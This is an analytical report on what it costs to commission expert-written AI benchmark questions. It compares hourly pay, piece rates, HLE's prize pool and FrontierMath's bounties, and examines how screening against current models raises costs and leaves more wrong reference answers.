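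A funder that wants outsiders to trust its scores could agree not to see the statements or solutions of some problems. At the advertised rates, 50 of these problems would cost $15,000 to $50,000 in question payments, the same as the 50 for which Epoch AI withheld only the solutions. Someone else could pay for them to remove the funder's influence altogether.

Joseph Myers, another participant in the online discussion, preferred a stricter system in which the organizers run the models without internet access, use each problem only once and never give it to the developers. The AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition funded by the trading firm XTX, works this way. This system costs more because every round of testing needs new questions. A $500 problem costs $50 per test if its owner uses it to test ten models over time, but $500 if the organizers retire it after testing one.

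### Who pays for a rejected draft

With hourly pay, the commissioner bears the risk that a draft will fail. With a piece rate, the writer does. Suppose a draft takes *h* hours and a share *a* of drafts is accepted:

**hourly contract: writers' pay per accepted question = hourly rate × *h* ÷ *a***

**piece-rate contract: writer's earnings per hour = piece rate × *a* ÷ *h***

The table compares an hourly rate of $75 with a piece rate of $1,000 per accepted question, assuming each draft takes eight hours. The two contracts cost the same when 60% of drafts are accepted.

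| Share of drafts accepted | Hourly contract: pay per accepted question | Piece-rate contract: pay per accepted question | Piece-rate contract: writer's earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $750 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 60% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $75 |
| 25% | $2,400 | $1,000 | $31.25 |

The commissioner's price stays at $1,000 in the last row, but few specialists will keep working for $31.25 an hour, so the commissioner will have to raise the rate or find new writers. A piece rate keeps a bad month from raising the commissioner's costs, but it can't keep them down if most writers cannot meet the standard. The acceptance rate can also fall through no fault of the writers, for example if a stronger model comes out mid-contract and the commissioner starts screening drafts with it.

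Epoch AI's contract split the risk of rejected questions, but writers bore most of it. A full-time writer who expected $10,000 a month would earn $6,000 if Epoch accepted only half the usual number of questions, and $2,000, or $12.50 an hour, if it accepted none.

Writers also have different incentives under the two kinds of contract. A writer on hourly pay can spend another afternoon checking a solution without losing money, but has no financial reason to finish, so the commissioner has to supervise the work or find another incentive. In its 2026 listing at $72 to $80 an hour, Mercor offered strong contributors the chance of promotion based on both quality and output.

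A piece rate encourages writers to do just enough to get a question accepted. If all questions earned the same, they would write the easiest ones that reviewers would let through. Epoch AI's scale was meant to counter this by paying more for harder questions, using criteria that writers could see before they signed. The highest rate was 3.3 times the lowest, and the expected output ranged from 30 to 100 questions, which is the same ratio. Epoch AI therefore seems to have assumed that a writer could produce ten easy questions in the time that three hard ones take. If the hardest questions took five times as long as the easy ones, writers would earn more by writing easy ones.

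Commissioners can also pay reviewers per review. Mercor's *IMO Experts*, a 2026 listing for people with experience of mathematics competitions, offers payment for each accepted problem or review, and the amount varies with difficulty, quality and efficiency. Commissioners can then see the price of a review in the budget, which they can't under Epoch AI's contract. But a reviewer paid this way earns more by working faster, so someone has to check the reviews too.

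Neither contract makes a writer pay for a mistake that comes to light after acceptance. FrontierMath's 2026 audit showed that this can matter a great deal. A commissioner could hold back part of each fee, say $200 of $1,000, until someone has solved the question independently. Writers would probably ask for a higher fee, especially if the check might take months.

Epoch AI ran a pilot before it advertised its rates, and a commissioner in an unfamiliar field could do the same. The commissioner would pay a few writers by the hour and record how long each draft took and how many were accepted. If the writers earned $75 an hour, took ten hours per draft and had 60% of their drafts accepted, paying $1,250 per accepted question would give later writers the same hourly income.

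## Prizes and bounties for questions that models fail

Under a piece rate, writers are paid for every accepted question. Commissioners can promise less by offering a prize pool or a bounty instead. A prize pool is a fixed sum that judges divide among the writers of the best questions, with nothing paid for the rest. A bounty is a stated reward for each question that a named AI model fails to answer. HLE had a prize pool, and Epoch AI offered a bounty for the hardest FrontierMath problems.

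### The prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam

CAIS and Scale AI announced the prizes on September 16, 2024, and set a deadline of November 1. Scale AI put up $500,000. CAIS also offered co-authorship of the resulting paper to anyone with an accepted question, and people with more accepted questions would appear higher in the author list.

| Questions | Number | Prize each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
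| The best | 50 | $5,000 | $250,000 |
| The next best | 500 | $500 | $250,000 |
| The rest of the 2,500 public questions | at least 1,950 | $0 | $0 |

Half of the prize money went to 50 questions. The pool averages $200 per question across the whole public set. At least 1,950 public questions won no prize, and the number could be higher because some prizes may have gone to questions in the hidden set or to published questions that the organizers later removed.

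The prize pool works out to about $7 for each of the more than 70,000 logged attempts. The price per idea may be higher, since a writer could change the numbers in a question that didn't stump the models and try again.

Staff from the two organizations judged the entries. Under the announced terms, they could reward either quality or novelty compared with other questions, and their decisions were final. Scale AI's employees and current contractors could not win.

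HLE's $200 average paid only for writing, while the same amount for a GPQA question covered two hours of work, including five checks. HLE's reviewers came from Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. The $500,000 does not include their pay or the staff's.

The $500,000 pool is also a poor measure of what the writing was worth, because most accepted questions earned nothing. *EternalMath* (2026), which proposes generating mathematics questions by computer, nonetheless cites it as a reflection of the labor costs of expert-written sets. At GPQA's half hour per question and $100 an hour, writing the roughly 13,000 drafts that passed HLE's screening would have cost $650,000, not counting failed attempts. A commissioner who budgets $200 per question for similar work is relying on specialists to donate much of their time.

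### What the writers received

Cesare Ardito, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, described the work in a blog post, *Humanity's last exam*. The prizes and co-authorship attracted him, as did the impression that the organizers wanted the best questions rather than the most. He also liked that the submission page let him try a question on five models at once, some of which were not free elsewhere.

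He began with group theory questions for good undergraduates and then tried his master's notes, without success. The basic models failed most of his harder questions, but o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved them on the first try. In three cases, the AI found a better answer than the one he had in mind. The models finally failed some questions from his doctoral subject, but after several more weeks he had run out of ideas there and returned to his old notebooks and textbooks. Two of his questions were included in the set.

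Hyunwoo Park had 14 questions accepted, 12 in the public set and two in the private one, and received $500, or about $36 per accepted question. Ignoring time spent on drafts that failed, Park would have earned about $71 an hour if each accepted question took half an hour, and about $18 an hour if each took two hours.

An economist who described the process in *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) became a co-author but won no money. Marc Roth and Søren Riis of Queen Mary University of London were among the top 50 winners and received cash. Their university publicized the result in *EECS researchers win prestigious AI benchmark competition*.

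These few accounts come from people whose questions were accepted, and those who gave up after a dozen failures had less reason to write about it. The accounts still show that payment was only weakly related to effort, since a writer with 14 accepted questions could earn a tenth of what another earned for one.

### $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve

Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of 50 research-level problems, which can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI offered mathematicians $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. The problems came in slowly, so Epoch AI held a meeting in Berkeley, California, on May 17 and 18, 2025, to finish the set.

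Thirty mathematicians attended the symposium and split into groups of six. They received a travel stipend, and Epoch AI expected them to prepare a problem in advance that tested a technique from their own research. Colleagues from nearby fields then helped them make their problems harder for AI. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists five judges, one for each of five branches of mathematics. In a small prize competition alongside Epoch AI's bounty, the judges were also to choose the best problem from the whole Tier 4 project, based on originality, depth and how long it was likely to resist AI.

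Writing problems that the model couldn't solve was difficult. Ken Ono, one of the judges, gave it a problem that experts in his field would recognize as an open question in number theory. The model spent two minutes on the literature, tried a simpler version, and had a correct solution within about ten minutes, so a problem like that would have earned its writer nothing.

By the end of the weekend, the group had found 10 problems that o4-mini could not solve:

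**30 people × 2 days ÷ 10 problems = 6 person-days per problem**

A rate of $7,500 per problem works out to $1,250 per person-day, or $156 an hour for an eight-hour day. This overstates the pay because it leaves out preparation. If each mathematician had spent three days preparing, the total would rise to 150 person-days, or 15 per problem, and the pay would fall to $62.50 an hour, the same as the estimated earnings of a full-time writer on the earlier FrontierMath contract.

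The rewards for the ten problems would come to $75,000. Travel, at an assumed $1,500 per person, would add $45,000 and bring the cost of each problem to $12,000, before any payment to judges or staff.

If each participant brought one problem, about one in three succeeded, so the $7,500 reward averaged $2,500 per problem brought. This is a little more than the $1,760 to $2,000 estimated earlier for a research problem that one specialist writes and another solves independently. The reward looks generous mainly because it also had to compensate participants for the likelihood of failure.

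Rewards for the problems in the final Tier 4 set came to at most $375,000, assuming that each of the 50 problems earned the full reward. The true figure may be lower, since o4-mini scored 6.3% on Tier 4 in July 2025 (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*), which is three of the 48 private problems. Those three may still have earned the reward, because a model can fail a problem on one run and solve it on the next. The $375,000 excludes travel, judging, the award for the best problem and Epoch AI's staff.

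Part of the money paid for a more independent test than the original FrontierMath contract provided, under which Epoch AI withheld only solutions. For Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. At $7,500 each, those 20 would have cost $150,000. In Epoch AI's test, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see. There is no sign in these small samples that access helped.

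### Later offers

*Soohak* offered money to both invited specialists and the public, though its payments for accepted questions resemble a piece rate more than a bounty. Son and colleagues report that the five invited contributors who submitted the most questions were all students. They submitted 434 questions between them, mainly for the easier part of the set, and none was among the five top earners. The top three earners from the public earned $1,703 in total, an average of about $570 each.

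Open offers of money also bring administrative work. Contributors to *Soohak* had to sign confidentiality agreements and give up their rights to the questions before being paid. The organizers invited the five students to their office to confirm that AI had not written their questions.

Contributors to *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test built largely from existing exam questions, choose between pay and authorship. The pay is *N* × (*r* + *b*) × *m*, where *N* is the number of questions, *r* is a base rate of $0.50 to $0.70, *b* is $0.05 if someone has to extract the questions by hand, and *m* is a bonus factor of 1.05 or 1.10 for covering several subjects. A contributor who chooses authorship therefore gives up about $158 for 300 questions, the smallest contribution in the scheme, and up to $1,650 for 2,000 questions.

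HLE's writers did not have to make this choice, since a prize winner could also be an author.

### Trick questions, obscure facts and wrong answers

Both schemes reward writers for questions that models fail, but a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. The HLE organizers told writers to avoid trick questions because these can exploit a weakness of the models without testing advanced knowledge. Human reviewers therefore had to approve every question that got through the screening.

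The economist's family had a question rejected under this rule. A son suggested asking for hyperfactorials, which multiply 1¹ × 2² × 3³ and so on up to a chosen number. Every model failed on some fairly small cases, but the reviewers thought the question was too simple. A bounty with no such review would have paid the full reward.

Obscure questions are harder to rule out. Phan and colleagues accepted questions on highly specific topics, including trivia and local customs, if experts could agree on the answer. One published question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A model that has never encountered this fact will probably fail, however well it reasons.

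Ardito's experience suggests that the screening pushed writers in this direction. He found that models handled hard questions on popular topics much better than questions from less common fields. His doctoral material passed even though he considered parts of his master's course more difficult, and he suspected that the models had seen less of the doctoral material in training. He wrote one of his two accepted questions after noticing a model guessing, and designed it so that the obvious guess was wrong.

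*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of research-level questions, has stricter rules. A question must not make a model fail merely because it misreads a symbol, such as taking a variable named π for the number, or has not learned the source material. Solutions may therefore rely only on publicly accessible work, whereas HLE allowed questions based on unpublished research. The Leipzig organizers also accept questions that up to three of their five models can solve, so writers have less reason to look for oddities.

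Questions about obscure facts are fair in a test of how much a model knows, but a high score on them is weak evidence of its ability to do research. A prize jury can prefer questions that require reasoning, but a commissioner offering a bounty needs to write that preference into the terms or let judges refuse questions.

A model will also fail a question if the reference answer is wrong, because the grader rejects the correct one. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem and that another problem was misstated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a larger audit that June led it to correct 12 Tier 4 problems and remove seven. If all seven had earned the reward, Epoch AI spent $52,500 on problems it later removed.

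The audit does not prove that the bounty encouraged mistakes. It changed or removed 38% of the Tier 4 problems, compared with 43% of the 300 problems in the lower tiers, where writers were paid on a different scale. It removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the others, but the seven problems removed from Tier 4 are too few to separate the effect of the bounty from that of the harder mathematics.

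### One model on one date

Each scheme also judges difficulty against the models available at the time. HLE questions that competed for money had to be too hard for models available in the autumn of 2024. The organizers kept accepting questions after the November deadline, but offered only co-authorship, not prizes. DeepSeek-R1 came out after the deadline and is not in the screening panel that Phan and colleagues describe, so it was not used to remove questions it could answer.

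R1 could therefore have had an advantage over o1, which was on the panel, but their scores were almost the same. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, gives 8.5% for R1 on the text-only questions and 8.0% for o1 on the full set. The questions were apparently hard for models of that generation, including those the organizers had not used for screening. Newer models scored higher, with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5, although their developers could by then see the public questions.

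Epoch AI's bounty depended on whether a single model failed the problem. By the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro later in 2025, nine of the 48 private Tier 4 problems had been solved at least once by some model. If all nine had earned the reward, Epoch AI would have paid $67,500 for problems that AI could solve within months. Those problems could still help distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, so the money was not wasted. But a commissioner who wants problems that no current model can solve has to test them on more than one model.

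Whether a question qualifies for a bounty also depends on how many runs the model gets. A model that solves a problem on one run in five has an 80% chance of failing a single run, but only a 33% chance of failing five in a row. A commissioner who allows one run will often pay for a problem that the model can solve. The terms of a bounty should therefore state the exact model, its settings, the tools it may use and the number of runs. Otherwise, a writer and a commissioner can disagree in good faith about whether the model failed.

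Writers also need to know how long the offer stands. If a stronger model replaces the named one when a mathematician is halfway through a month's work on a problem, the chance of earning $7,500 may fall sharply. A commissioner could promise to judge each problem against the model current when the writer registered it, and accept that some problems will be too easy for newer models by the time they are delivered.

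### Fairness to unpaid writers

At most 550 of HLE's nearly 1,000 contributors can have won money, and fewer did if anyone won more than once. Some of the others did a lot of work. Tung Nguyen of Texas A&M University wrote 73 of the public questions, the second-most of any contributor, according to *Scientists built the hardest AI test in history*. At the average of $200 per question, those would be worth $14,600, but having many questions accepted did not entitle a contributor to payment.

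The organizers offered large prizes and co-authorship to attract qualified experts and good questions. They stated the prizes in advance, and participation was voluntary. For a researcher, a place on a widely cited paper can be worth more than a few hundred dollars. Park was pleased that co-authoring a paper with the mathematician Richard Stanley had reduced his Erdős number, the number of co-authorship steps between him and Paul Erdős.

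Sharing authorship with a thousand others differs from ordinary authorship, though. The *Nature* paper appeared under CAIS, Scale AI and a contributors' consortium, with the individuals listed at the end. A professor can put this on a CV, but people outside academia may get little from it.

A commercial sponsor that relies on volunteers can also expect people to compare what it pays with its wealth. The economist had thought $500,000 incredibly generous until June 2025, when Scale AI sold a 49% stake to Meta for $14.8 billion. Nobody has shown how much of that value came from HLE, and most presumably came from Scale's main business of supplying training data.

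Bounties also leave some people unpaid. If 30 mathematicians each bring a problem and ten succeed, the other 20 receive only their travel stipend. But a bounty applies the same test to everyone, while a losing entrant in a prize competition may never learn why the judges preferred another question.

### Choosing between them

| | Prize pool | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner's total cost | Fixed in advance | Grows with each success unless capped |
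| Price per question | Falls as more good questions arrive | Fixed in advance |
| Writer's pay for a good question | Depends on the other entries | Known, if the model fails |
| Who decides | Judges | The model, then reviewers |
| Documented example | $200 average for 2,500 questions | $7,500 for each Tier 4 problem |

A prize pool suits a commissioner who wants thousands of questions in many subjects and can offer something besides money. HLE offered authorship of a paper, and it had a memorable name and two well-known organizers. An unknown company with a private question set can't offer authorship, so specialists would have to decide whether to contribute based on their odds of winning a prize. About one in 24 of the drafts that passed HLE's screening won a prize. The average payment across all the drafts that passed was $38, which would buy 23 minutes of a specialist's time at $100 an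 hour.

A bounty works better for a small number of very hard problems, where only a few people in the world could write each one and would want to know the reward before they start. The commissioner has to cap the number of rewards to limit the total cost. A bounty can also delay the set, because fewer problems qualify as the named model improves, and the budget may go unspent while the set remains unfinished. Epoch AI had to add a meeting, with travel costs, to complete Tier 4.

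Paying every writer a little would reduce the unfairness without raising the total cost. With HLE's $500,000 budget, the organizers could have kept the 50 prizes of $5,000 and replaced the 500 smaller ones with $100 for each of the 2,500 public questions. Park would have received $1,200 for his 12 public questions instead of $500, while a writer whose only accepted question won a $500 prize would have received $400 less. The drawback, as usual with piece rates, is that some writers would aim only for the minimum standard.

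Reviewers, whom HLE's prizes left out, can also compete for rewards. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) describes a tournament in which reviewers compete for bonuses, and uses a theoretical model to compare it with flat pay. Because the comparison depends on the model's assumptions, it is a reason to run a trial rather than proof that a tournament saves money.

A commissioner could hold back part of a bounty, as it could with a piece rate. For example, Epoch AI could have paid half of the $7,500 when o4-mini failed and the other half once another mathematician solved the problem and reached the same answer.

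## Screening drafts against current models

Screening eliminates drafts that current models answer correctly, but only after someone has spent paid or unpaid time writing them. Running the models costs little compared with an expert's time, so the main cost of screening is the work lost on eliminated drafts. That cost depends on how often the models succeed, and it rises very steeply once they solve most drafts.

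### How a draft goes through screening

For HLE, each model on the panel received the question with a standard instruction to reason first and finish with a final answer. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each final answer with the reference answer. If enough models failed, the writer could send the question to human reviewers.

Phan and colleagues encouraged writers to change a draft, for instance by adding answer options, if a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. They also told reviewers to check that the models had really failed, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected a correct answer.

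Models on the panel still solved some of the finished questions because a model's answers vary from run to run. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the public set. o1 scored 8.0%, or about 200 questions, some of which may be multiple-choice questions it had already answered correctly during screening. The organizers chose to keep such questions.

Several runs per draft give a more reliable result than one. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions in a European setting, scores each draft by the share of checklist items that a model's answer covers. It averages five runs and rejects the draft if the average is above 60%.

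Some projects also screen for memorized answers. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and use facts in a large collection of documents. It first dropped every question that a model could answer without the documents, and found that the models had memorized a surprising number of old financial statistics. It then tested the remaining questions on agents that could search the collection.

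### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

HLE has the best-documented screening of any large expert-written set. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports the number of candidate questions.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged attempts | over 70,000 | | 100% |
| Drafts that passed screening | about 13,000 | 19% | 19% |
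| Candidates for the final set | about 6,000 | 46% | 9% |
| Public questions | 2,500 | 42% | 4% |

The public set had 3,000 questions at first and 2,700 in a later version, but the last figure in the table is about 4% for any of these sizes. The organizers accepted slightly more questions than the table shows because some went into the private set. Human selection was about as strict as the model screening, since only 19% of the drafts that passed screening became public questions.

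Each retry of the same question counts as another attempt, so the 81% figure doesn't measure the share of questions that the models solved. If writers made three attempts per question on average, the 70,000 attempts would represent about 23,000 questions, and more than half of those would have passed the screening.

The cost also depends on how many of the drafts were retries. At $100 an hour and GPQA's half hour per question, writing 70,000 separate drafts would have cost $3.5 million, or $1,400 per public question. If there were only 23,000 questions and the retries took no time, writing them would have cost about $1.2 million, or $470 per public question.

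### What a surviving draft costs

The drafts that pass screening have to carry the cost of those that don't:

**cost of a surviving draft = drafting cost ÷ (1 − share of drafts that models solve)**

The table assumes that each draft costs $300 to write.

| Share of drafts that models solve | Survivors per 100 drafts | Cost of each survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | $600 |
| 80% | 20 | $1,500 |
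| 90% | 10 | $3,000 |
| 97% | 3 | $10,000 |

The cost of each question that survives screening doubles whenever the share of drafts that models get wrong halves. Raising model accuracy from 50% to 60% adds $150 to that cost, while raising it from 90% to 97% adds $7,000. A budget based on last year's models can therefore be far too low, even if new models are only slightly better.

The commissioner can save some money by screening drafts against current models before experts check them. If a draft costs $300, a check costs $100, and models solve 90% of drafts, each question the models fail to solve costs $3,100 when experts check only those questions, compared with $4,000 when they check every draft.

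The formula assumes that the writer throws away each solved draft and starts again, but revising is cheaper. If a revision costs $60 and each new version still has a 90% chance of being solved, a draft needs nine revisions on average, and a question that passes costs $300 + 9 × $60 = $840. Dai and colleagues revised questions this way for *ELAIPBENCH*, where two-thirds of the questions failed the first test on AI models. Had the writers discarded those questions, they would have needed about three drafts for each one that passed.

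If a writer keeps making small changes to a question, the model may eventually get it wrong by chance, so a commissioner who allows revisions should test the final version several times.

As with other rejected drafts, who bears this cost depends on the contract. At a 90% solve rate, a commissioner who pays by the hour pays the full $3,000 for each accepted question. Under a piece rate, the commissioner still pays $1,000, but the writer earns only $100 on average for each $300 draft. A prize pool also leaves the loss with the writers, and the roughly 57,000 failed attempts at HLE cost the organizers little more than the model runs. Even the $7,500 bounty for FrontierMath's Tier 4 would cover the writers' failures at this rate only if a draft cost $750 or less.

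### Screening rates in newer sets

Few projects report how many drafts they started with, but some from 2026 do. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test of architectural understanding for models that can process images, also shows how much the results depend on the pass rule. The researchers generated 2,200 questions automatically and tried them on four models. The last column applies the $300 drafting cost to their results, although machine-written questions would cost much less.

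| Rule | Questions that pass | Share | Cost of each survivor at $300 per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model is right | 147 | 7% | $4,490 |
| At most one of the four is right | 403 | 18% | $1,638 |
| At most two are right | 1,013 | 46% | $652 |

Accepting questions even if one model answered them correctly would cut the price by almost two-thirds. The researchers chose the most lenient of the three rules and then reviewed all 1,013 questions by hand.

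*KMMMU* (2026), which started from existing Korean exam questions, used the strictest screening rule. Its researchers tried the questions on four models in turn and removed whatever each one solved. Of 68,214 questions, 3,466 (5%) remained, though an unknown share of the others were removed as near-duplicates. Discarding so many is affordable when the questions already exist, but if each had cost $300 to write, the cost per remaining question would have been about $5,900.

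*OfficeQA Pro* dropped fewer questions. Two agents both solved 113 of the 246 questions that had passed the memory test, which left 133 (54%) for the hard set.

In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), the researchers found only after the 599 candidate tasks had been written that leading models scored too high on them to be easily told apart. They grouped the tasks into "worlds", ranked each eligible world by the models' scores on its 16 hardest tasks, and kept the ten worlds with the lowest scores. If the final set contains 16 tasks from each, it has 160, or 27% of the original pool.

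These rates depend on the writers, the models and the pass rule, so a commissioner can't rely on a rate from another project. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If models solve 45 of 50 pilot drafts, the true share of drafts they can solve could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, and the cost of each draft that passes screening could be from about $1,400 to $7,500.

### Why wrong answers survive

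Screening also makes the surviving drafts less reliable, because a draft with a wrong reference answer passes even when the models solve it correctly.

Suppose 10 out of 100 drafts have wrong reference answers and models solve 90% of the sound ones. Screening removes 81 of the 90 sound drafts and leaves nine. If no model ever gives one of the wrong reference answers, all ten faulty drafts survive too, and they make up 53% of the remaining 19. In general, if a share *w* of the drafts is wrong and models solve a share *s* of the sound ones:

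**wrong share after screening = *w* ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *s*))**

| Share of sound drafts that models solve | Sound survivors | Wrong survivors | Wrong share | Drafting cost per sound survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 10 | 10% | $333 |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 18% | $667 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 53% | $3,333 |
| 97% | 2.7 | 10 | 79% | $11,111 |

The writers are equally careful in every row, and only the models have improved. The faulty drafts also make the project look cheaper than it is. In the third row, the commissioner gets 19 surviving drafts for $30,000, or $1,579 each, but only nine are usable.

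If more careful writers got only 2% of the drafts wrong, the share of wrong questions left after screening at 90% would be 17% instead of 53%.

Human review leaves a larger share of wrong answers in a question set that has already been screened. Suppose reviewers catch eight of every ten wrong answers and never reject a sound question. Without screening, they would leave two wrong answers among 92 questions, or 2%. After screening at 90%, the same reviewers would leave two among 11, or 18%. A commissioner who screens with stronger models therefore needs more thorough checks afterward. HLE's reviews of three to five minutes were short for that.

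*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an older experiment with a similar pattern. The researchers filtered four existing question sets with 18 models. In two of the sets, five people had labeled each question. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less the labelers had agreed on the questions that remained. The researchers could not tell whether these questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabeled. The models were much weaker and the questions much easier than today's, but the effect should not depend on either.

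The results for *ELAIPBENCH* are also suspicious. Dai and colleagues label a question "hard" if the last human checker answered it incorrectly. No model they tested solved more than two of the 209 hard questions, although GPT-5 solved most of the others. If each question has four options, even random guessing should have solved more than two. This result would be expected if many of the 209 reference answers were wrong. The writers may also have been good at setting traps, and another colleague had reached every reference answer from the quoted evidence.

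### When models agree with a wrong answer

The calculation assumes that models never match a wrong reference answer. They sometimes do, because a model can make the same mistake as the writer or, in a multiple-choice question, guess the option that was wrongly marked as correct. Screening then removes the faulty draft.

If models match a share *m* of the wrong answers, *w* becomes *w* × (1 − *m*) in both places where it stands alone in the formula. In the example with a 90% solve rate, matching 30% of the wrong answers lowers the share of surviving questions with wrong answers from 53% to 44%, and matching half lowers it to 36%. The share stays at its original 10% only if models match wrong answers as often as they solve sound questions, which is unlikely for questions with short numerical answers.

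There is good evidence that matching happens. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that in several older sets, including GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the share of flawed questions was higher than the share that leading models got wrong. The models must therefore have given the expected answer to some flawed questions. However, these sets had been public for years, so the models may have memorized some of the answers, which they couldn't have done with an unpublished draft.

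Comparing a weak model's results with a strong model's can help find errors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that when the weak model does better on a question, the reference answer is often wrong but plausible. Its filter kept a question only if the strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's, or if the weak model never solved it. A commissioner could use the same comparison to decide which drafts an expert should check first. It doesn't help with questions that neither model ever solves, which are the ones most likely to survive strict screening.

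### Bias against the screening models

A draft passes because particular models failed it, so the finished set reflects those models' weaknesses more than other models'. Phang and colleagues ranked 18 models before and after filtering. When they filtered a set with one of the models, that model usually fell several places and never rose. The ranking of the other models also changed depending on which model they filtered with, partly because scores had become so similar that a few questions could change the order. On one set, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

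They found signs of the same bias when people wrote questions to defeat a model, as HLE's contributors did. In two rounds of one such set, the model the writers had tried to fool later scored well below chance, while most other models scored close to chance.

HLE's early scores show little sign of a large bias. Grok 2, which was not on the panel, scored 3.0%, close to GPT-4o's 2.7%. Using models from three companies may have limited the bias, since nearly all of them had to get a question wrong for it to pass the screening.

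The choice of screening models is more sensitive when the company commissioning the test also has models competing on it. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI science test whose writers had to revise or discard questions that the company's internal models solved. Wang, Lin and colleagues expect the test to be biased against those models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad-style questions with 77%, one point ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and its lead might have been larger without the screening. A developer that screened only with a rival's models would put the rival at a disadvantage, and outsiders might not notice unless the developer named the models it used.

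One solution is to screen drafts with models that will not be in the comparison. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) did this for a test of factual knowledge, keeping only questions that five downloadable models had all failed, and then used the test to compare commercial models. If the downloadable models are weaker than the commercial ones, more drafts will pass and each accepted question will cost less, but the set may be too easy for the commercial models.

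Adding a second model to the screening panel can remove more drafts, even if that model is weaker than the first. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), which generates research questions by computer, a weaker Llama model solved about a fifth of the questions that gpt-oss-120b had failed. Requiring both models to fail would therefore raise the cost of each remaining question by about 27%.

### Keeping questions that models can solve

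A commissioner can keep some of the drafts that current models solve. *OfficeQA Pro* contains 133 hard questions, and a larger version of the set also includes 113 easier ones. If each of the 246 questions had cost $300 to write, the cost per question would have been $555 for the hard set alone and $300 for the full set.

The easier questions also make the set more informative about weaker models. If every model scores close to zero, small differences between them mean little. Phan and colleagues warn against reading small changes near zero on HLE as progress. A set of varied difficulty can show how a small, cheap model compares with a large one, or how far a model has improved over several versions. *EuroExec* keeps 100 hard questions and 137 of medium difficulty for which the model's answers covered up to half of the checklist.

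Questions that a model solves are also less likely to have wrong reference answers, since a model independently reaching the same answer is some evidence that it is correct. In the example with ten wrong drafts out of 100, keeping every draft would mean that 10% of the final questions are wrong instead of 53%.

Easy questions stop separating the best models sooner than hard ones do, and they cost as much to run. A developer that only wants to compare its next model with the strongest competitors may learn little from questions they can all solve. It could still keep a few dozen to check the test itself, because when a strong model suddenly fails easy questions, the cause may be a formatting or software problem.

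## Checking the answers and paying for errors

Screening leaves a higher share of wrong reference answers among the drafts that pass, so people who check the answers afterward have to catch most of these errors. GPQA, HLE and FrontierMath paid for very different amounts of checking, and later audits show how many errors remained.

### Two expert attempts for each GPQA question

GPQA's two expert checks cost about $50 per question. Across the full, unfiltered collection, the experts gave the same answer as the question's writer 65% of the time.

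Some of the disagreements came from experts' slips on sound questions. The organizers read all the responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had admitted or described a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement gives 74%:

**65% + (25% × 35%) ≈ 74%**

The other 26% is a rough upper limit on the share of faulty questions, since experts also make mistakes they don't notice. The true share could be higher, because an expert can agree with a wrong answer.

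The Diamond subset keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. He guesses that the share is near the top of that range but has not measured it.

Some errors stayed in the questions after an expert had spotted them. One question on quantum computing misused a technical term and contained a wrong formula. The first expert agreed with the writer's answer and noted that a solver could find it by elimination. The second pointed out the misused term, but writers revised their questions only once, after the first check. A second revision would have taken the writer a few more minutes.

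### Reviews of a few minutes

Phan and colleagues gave each HLE question one to three short reviews in the first round, which would cost $5 to $25 at GPQA's hourly rate. Reviewers did not have to verify long solutions.

Before the release, the organizers checked a sample more thoroughly by having students from leading American universities solve 200 questions in full. The organizers, writers and students discussed each suspected error until they agreed. They found recurring kinds of imprecise question, such as those whose answers were open-ended or depended on rounding. The organizers removed or revised similar questions throughout the set and then audited another 200. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives a final estimate that experts disagree with the reference answer on 15.4% of the public questions, which would be about 385 questions.

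An outside audit in 2025 found a higher error rate in chemistry and biology. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to check HLE's 321 text-only questions in those subjects. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted version of the questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

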